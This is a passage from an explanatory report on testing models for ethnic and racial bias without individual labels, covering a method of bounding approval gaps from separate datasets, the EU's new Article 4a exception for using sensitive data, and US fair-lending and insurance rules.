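In other cases, the firm never receives the labels, but another dataset contains them. Linking the two datasets person by person is often impossible. For example, privacy rules can limit sharing between government agencies (*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, 2026). To avoid linking individual records, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) combine the totals from two datasets in *Beyond Internal Data*.

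In their example, a bank's model uses savings s and occupation o to decide on loans. The bank doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity e, but the census shows how ethnicity varies by occupation. The approval rate for an ethnic group is

$$p(\hat y=1\mid e)=\sum_{s,o} p(\hat y=1\mid s,o)\;p(s,o\mid e)$$

The bank knows the first factor because it has the model. Neither dataset contains the second, because neither records both savings and ethnicity. If savings, ethnicity and occupation each have two values, there are eight unknown probabilities, one for each combination. The two datasets give six independent equations, so they leave two quantities undetermined, namely the association between savings and ethnicity within each of the two occupations.

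Suppose a population of 1,000 people looks like this (the figures are invented):

| Occupation | People | Ethnic minority | High savings | Minority with high savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 500 | 100 | 300 | 0 to 100 |
| Manual | 500 | 200 | 150 | 0 to 150 |

The third column comes from the census, the fourth comes from the bank's data, and the last shows which values are still possible. If the model approves everyone with high savings, between 0 and 250 of its 450 approvals go to the 300 people in the minority, and the rest go to the majority. The majority's approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 64 percentage points higher than the minority's to 55 points lower.

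The range depends on how much the model uses the variable that only the bank has. If the model ignored savings and approved all office workers, it would approve 33% of the minority and 57% of the majority, a gap of exactly 24 points.

Ramineni and colleagues try 100 values for each of the two free quantities, which gives 10,000 possible joint distributions, and calculate the gap for each. In 25,000 simulated cases, the resulting range always contained the true value, but its average width was 56.9 percentage points for the difference in approval rates and 1.828 for their ratio, known as disparate impact. A range that wide for the ratio could run from 0.4, where the minority's approval rate is less than half the majority's, to 2.2, where it is more than double.

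They suggest estimating the gap as the average of the possible values, because this differed from the true gap by only 0.002 on average. But that figure is small because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The standard deviation of the error was 0.151, so an estimate for a single bank could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points. The average also treats every combination on the grid as equally likely, which neither dataset supports.

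A bank could instead assume that savings and ethnicity are unrelated among people with the same occupation. In the table above, this gives approval rates of 40% for the minority and 47% for the majority. Ramineni and colleagues tested this assumption on three real datasets by splitting each in two. The estimated disparate impact was almost exactly right for COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants, but off by 0.047 for Adult, a census dataset about income, and by 0.178 for a German credit dataset. Someone with only the separate datasets couldn't tell how far off their estimate was.

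The range can still be informative. On a simplified version of Adult, every possible value of disparate impact by sex was below 0.8, the threshold below which US employment guidance treats a ratio as a possible sign of discrimination. The two halves shared one variable, marital status. The model's only other input was whether someone had large capital gains, which few people do, so the model probably relied mostly on marital status.

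The census population may also differ from the people who apply for loans. The method keeps the census mix of occupation and ethnicity, so it estimates the gap for the general population rather than for the bank's applicants.

Listing every possible distribution quickly becomes impractical. With five yes-or-no variables, two of them only in the bank's data and two only in the census, there are 18 free quantities and 10³⁶ combinations to try. When comparing two groups, the formulas of Kallus and colleagues avoid this by calculating the ends of the range directly, though they don't narrow the range.

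## European and American law on using sensitive data to test for bias

Comparing how a model treats ethnic groups requires knowing people's ethnicity, but laws meant to protect people often restrict collecting it. The main obstacle is privacy law in Europe and anti-discrimination law in American lending, on the theory that a lender who doesn't know an applicant's race will find it harder to discriminate. Both legal systems make exceptions for bias testing. In July 2026 the European Union widened its exception, while a new rule in the United States removed one of the main legal reasons for lenders to test.

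### The GDPR's ban and the first exception

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 bans processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Processing covers almost any use of data, including collection, storage and analysis.

EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds. Four of them (disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation) are also special categories of personal data under the GDPR (van Bekkum, 2025, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). Age and gender are not, so a company can test for age or gender bias under the GDPR's ordinary rules but needs an exception to test for ethnic bias.

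One exception is explicit consent, but consent has to be free, and a job applicant may be afraid to refuse. Another covers matters of "substantial public interest", but it applies only where an EU or national law provides for it. Van Bekkum knew of no national law that provided for it to correct bias in AI.

In an example based on a Dutch audit, a government agency uses students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home to look for those who falsely claim to live away from their parents. None of these variables records ethnicity, but together they might single out students from some ethnic groups. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably not settle whether they do, because they describe all residents instead of grant recipients. In the real audit, the auditors had no sensitive data and tested for bias against unprotected groups instead.

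The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, could not rely on the exception. High-risk uses include hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Dating apps are not on the list, so the developer of the Dutch dating app Breeze could not rely on the exception either, even though the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had told it in 2023 to change its algorithm to prevent discrimination.

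### Article 4a

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced Article 10(5) with a broader exception in a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Who may use sensitive data | Under | Duty to look for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Paragraph 1 | Yes, under Article 10, but not yet in force |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Paragraph 2 | Paragraph 2 creates none |
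| Providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | Paragraph 2 | Paragraph 2 creates none |

The providers' duty starts on 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A hiring system put on the market before 2 December 2027 generally falls under the duty only if its design later changes significantly. Providers can already use the exception to prepare.

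Paragraph 2 covers only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Its final sentence rules out any new duty to test for bias. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, however, so an organisation that does not test can be liable for discrimination caused by its model.

Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions, in addition to the GDPR's other rules:

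1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for finding and correcting the bias.
2. The organisation sets technical limits on reusing the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. It strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
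4. It does not send the data to other parties or let them access it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The processing must also be "strictly necessary". According to Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, the ordinary test of necessity requires an organisation to ask whether another method would intrude less on people's privacy, work about as well, and be reasonable to demand. A method is not more effective just because it saves money or effort, but an organisation need not choose a prohibitively expensive alternative.

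It is unclear how much the word "strictly" adds. Papageorgiou thinks it could mean either that the organisation has to show that correcting the bias is impossible without sensitive data, or that it only has to search harder for alternatives.

### Testing a hiring model for ethnic bias

Suppose an employer (the deployer) buys a model from a vendor (the provider) to shortlist job applicants, and wants to know whether the model disadvantages ethnic minorities. Under Article 10(5), only the vendor could have used the exception. Now the employer can too, because ethnic discrimination in hiring is illegal under EU law. If the employer had built the model itself or substantially modified the vendor's, it would count as a provider and fall under paragraph 1.

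The employer should first try data that don't identify anyone. It could run a name-swap test, but this would miss any disadvantage caused by how real applicants write or describe their careers. It could also combine its own totals with public statistics, as Ramineni and colleagues did, but the range of possible gaps would probably be too wide to be useful. The employer could cite either problem to help argue that other data are not enough.

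The employer could then ask applicants for their ethnicity on a separate form, store the answers under codes and keep them away from recruiters. Article 4a allows the employer to use the answers but doesn't oblige applicants to give them, so the sample may be incomplete. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into a checklist for recruiters, which still uses the old Article 10(5) numbering. One item is whether logs record who looked at the data, when and why.

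Suppose 1,000 people answer, 200 of them from minorities. The model shortlists 24 of these 200 (12%) and 160 of the other 800 (20%), a gap of 8 percentage points. The employer can use the data to investigate and correct this gap. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers a similar case and concludes that using ethnic data to correct the bias would probably be lawful if all the conditions were met. Reusing the data for other purposes would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

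The exception may be broader for the employer than for the vendor. Paragraph 1 refers to Article 10, which concerns the data used to train, validate and test a system. On van Bekkum's reading of the old exception, a provider could therefore examine its datasets but not look for biases encoded in the model or caused by using it in a new setting. Paragraph 2 does not refer to datasets, so read literally, it lets the employer examine the model's decisions directly, while the vendor's position is less certain. A court might still give the two paragraphs the same scope.

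### Repeated tests and outside auditors

The conditions on deletion and sharing fit a single test inside one organisation better than the repeated, independent tests that auditors recommend. Article 4a doesn't specify how these conditions apply to such tests, so the rest of this discussion is interpretation.

After correcting the model, the employer has to delete the ethnic data. But it can't tell whether the correction worked without testing again, so it could reasonably argue that the bias isn't "corrected" until a second test confirms the fix. If the first test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so the retention period sets the deadline for deletion. The employer could choose a long period, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

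The cautious approach is to collect new data for each test. Suppose the employer does this six months later with another 1,000 applicants, and the corrected model shortlists 16% of the minority applicants and 20% of the others. The gap has fallen from 8 points to 4, but the standard error of that change is also 4 points, so chance could explain it. The employer could get a better test by running the old and new models on the same new applicants. It would then have to keep the old model instead of the old ethnic data, and a vendor that updates its model online may not allow that.

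The employer can probably keep totals, such as the number of applicants shortlisted from each group, if nobody could identify a person from them. It would still have the results but could not reanalyse the data. For example, if it had recorded only totals by ethnicity, nobody could later check whether the model disadvantaged minority women. Deleting the sensitive data would also make it harder to repeat an assessment as late labels arrive, which Gosciak and colleagues recommend for medical records.

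The ban on access by "other parties" is a bigger obstacle because, read literally, it stops an outside auditor from seeing the ethnic data. An employer might argue that an auditor who works only on its instructions is a "processor" under the GDPR, and so is not one of these "other parties". The GDPR's definition of "third party" does exclude processors, but Article 4a says "other parties" and doesn't define the phrase. The argument would be weaker for an auditor who decides independently what to test. Even cloud storage raises the issue, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* tells recruiters to check that their hosting and testing environments allow no external access.

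An auditor could instead write the analysis code and have the employer run it and return the totals. This keeps the data with the employer, but the auditor has to trust the employer's labels and records, as Guidehouse trusts Meta's when it reviews Meta's advertising system.

Condition 4 also makes it harder to fix a bias once it is found. The employer has the applicants' ethnic data, but usually only the vendor can retrain the model. The employer can report a gap of 8 points but apparently can't send the vendor the labels needed for a method such as Group DRO, so the vendor would have to collect its own. Small employers with too few minority applicants for a useful test couldn't pool their data either. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) raised the related objection that the first draft of the exception gave data brokers no way to collect sensitive data for providers,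 and Article 4a does not solve this problem.

### Inferred ethnicity is still sensitive data

Papageorgiou concludes that a company would not avoid these rules by estimating ethnicity from names and addresses. An estimate that a particular person belongs to an ethnic group is sensitive data even if it is wrong, because the GDPR also protects inaccurate information about people. Proxy labels from BISG would therefore need an exception in Europe, just as reported ethnicity does.

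A surname or address may itself become sensitive data when a company uses it to infer ethnic origin. Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this to include data that reveals a sensitive attribute indirectly. It did so in a 2022 case from Lithuania, where publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. Papageorgiou attributes the interpretation to *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam scripts, rather than to the Lithuanian case. Some legal scholars would count the source data as sensitive only if the inference is intended or reliable. A bias test always makes the inference on purpose, so only the reliability condition could help a company, and only if its estimates were poor.

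An estimate for a whole group might not fall under the rule. If a company calculates that about 20% of its applicants belong to a minority, without labelling any individual, it is doubtful that the figure is personal data. The names used to calculate it are still personal data.

Strict necessity can favour either estimating people's groups or asking them, depending on the case. Estimating uses more data about each person and takes away their control over how the company classifies them. Papageorgiou argues that stored ethnic labels are easier to misuse than surnames, because someone who steals a list of surnames still has to work out each person's group. People's own answers usually make bias measurements more accurate, which is a reason to collect them if the company can do so safely.

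### Objections and the case for wider permission

The European Commission proposed Article 4a in November 2025. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities responded in the EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The EDPB brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. They supported the extension in principle, since systems outside the high-risk list can also harm people, but they asked for tighter limits. The final text follows several of their requests:

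| Request in January 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|
| Require strict necessity in every case, instead of "necessary" or "necessary and proportionate" | Adopted |
| Cover only biases that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination | Adopted |
| For systems that are not high-risk, require a sufficiently serious risk of harm | No separate threshold |
| Give examples of such systems | One example: tools that score applications for public permits or licences |
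| Make clear whether the extension creates a duty to test | States that it does not |

The remaining disagreement is over how much risk justifies collecting the data. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists the main arguments against an exception. Storing sensitive data is risky in itself, because the data can leak or lead to stigma and discrimination. Companies could use bias testing as a pretext for collecting the data. And having the data does not guarantee that anyone can remove the bias, because the methods are still immature.

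A ban also leaves people at risk. The EDPB and EDPS accept that a biased system in wide use may harm more people than the test would have put at risk. *Fairness versus privacy* argues that even methods that need less private data have to be developed and checked on real sensitive data, or their usefulness remains hypothetical. Article 4a does little for this research because it covers providers and deployers, and university researchers are often neither. The ban on sharing also stops companies from giving researchers data collected under the exception.

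The objection about immature methods justifies more caution about correcting bias than about measuring it. A company can measure a gap reliably even if it doesn't know how to close it, and the measurement may be reason enough to stop using the model. Giving auditors and researchers a secure way to analyse the data inside the company would probably improve testing more than extending the exception to more companies.

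### Why American mortgage lenders record race

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other attributes. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally bars them from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. This is meant to keep the information out of lending decisions, but as a result, a company offering car loans or credit cards usually has no race labels for an audit.

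Mortgages are the main exception. Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in 1975, amid concern that banks were refusing to lend in some neighbourhoods. In 1989 it also required lenders to report applicants' race and sex, partly to help regulators and the public find patterns of discrimination. Most mortgage lenders therefore have to ask for this information. Applicants can decline, but if they apply in person, the lender must then record their race from their appearance or surname, so some of the reported labels are guesses too.

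Regulation B allows other lenders to ask about race for a "self-test" designed to check whether they comply with the act. If a lender corrects any likely violation it finds, regulators and people who sue the lender generally can't use the results against it. This narrow exception brings American law closer to Article 4a than its general ban on asking about race suggests.

### The end of disparate-impact liability in Regulation B

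Regulation B had long treated disparate impact as a possible form of discrimination. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. Such a practice could be illegal if the lender had no legitimate business need for it, or if a less harmful practice would have met that need equally well. Suppose a car lender rejected anyone who had moved home twice in three years, and this rule excluded more Black than White applicants but hardly helped predict who would repay. The lender could have been liable even if it never intended to discriminate.

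On 22 April 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed this standard, effective 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, compares the old and new wording. Regulation B now states that the act does not provide for this "effects test". A neutral criterion still counts as discrimination if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people.

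The CFPB argues mainly that the act's wording does not cover disparate impact. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971, and that regulators had accepted them in lending for decades. Courts don't have to adopt the CFPB's reading, so borrowers can still argue that the act itself allows these claims.

The rule left the provisions on what lenders may ask unchanged. Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims, so the effect on testing depends on the type of loan:

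| | Mortgages | Car loans and credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Race on record | Usually | Usually not |
| Federal disparate-impact claims | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| State disparate-impact claims | In some states | In some states |

Mortgage lenders thus have the data and a federal legal reason to look for unequal effects. Car and credit card lenders usually lack the data, and the new rule weakens their reason to estimate it. The federal government is also trying to limit disparate-impact claims over mortgages. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on them, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims.

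Opponents of the CFPB rule have filed at least two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C. in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with the act and that the CFPB did not follow the required procedure. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The second suit was filed on 29 October and is also covered in Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers, who sued in federal court in Massachusetts. NCLC helps represent the plaintiffs, so its account of the rule is not neutral. Both cases appear to be pending.

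The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block a new disparate-impact rule in New Jersey (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). It argues that the rule pushes lenders to consider race in their decisions, which federal law forbids. The argument matters for correcting bias as well as measuring it. A lender can measure a racial gap without using race in any loan decision, but some corrections, such as separate cutoffs for each group, do use race in those decisions.

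### Insurance testing in Colorado and New York

States regulate most insurance in the United States, and two of them have taken different approaches to testing without race labels. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023, the state's insurance regulator published a draft rule that would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names, and compare approvals and prices between groups. A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in premiums, would have triggered further tests to find the variables responsible.

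New York's Department of Financial Services took a more flexible approach in a July 2024 circular letter to insurers. It expects them to check whether their data and models have a disproportionate adverse effect on protected groups. If they find such an effect, they should look for a legitimate explanation and then for a less discriminatory alternative. The department suggests several statistical measures but sets no threshold and prescribes no method for estimating race. Insurers need to run the numerical tests only where they have data on group membership or can reasonably infer it by accepted methods.

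Colorado's draft would make insurers' results easier to compare, but the same proxy's errors would affect all of them. If BIFSG overstated a gap in premiums by 29%, as it did for Black drivers in North Carolina, a true difference of 4% would appear as 5.2% and trigger further tests. If it understated a gap, an insurer could avoid those tests. New York's approach lets an insurer choose a proxy that suits its customers, but it also lets the insurer choose one that happens to show a smaller gap.
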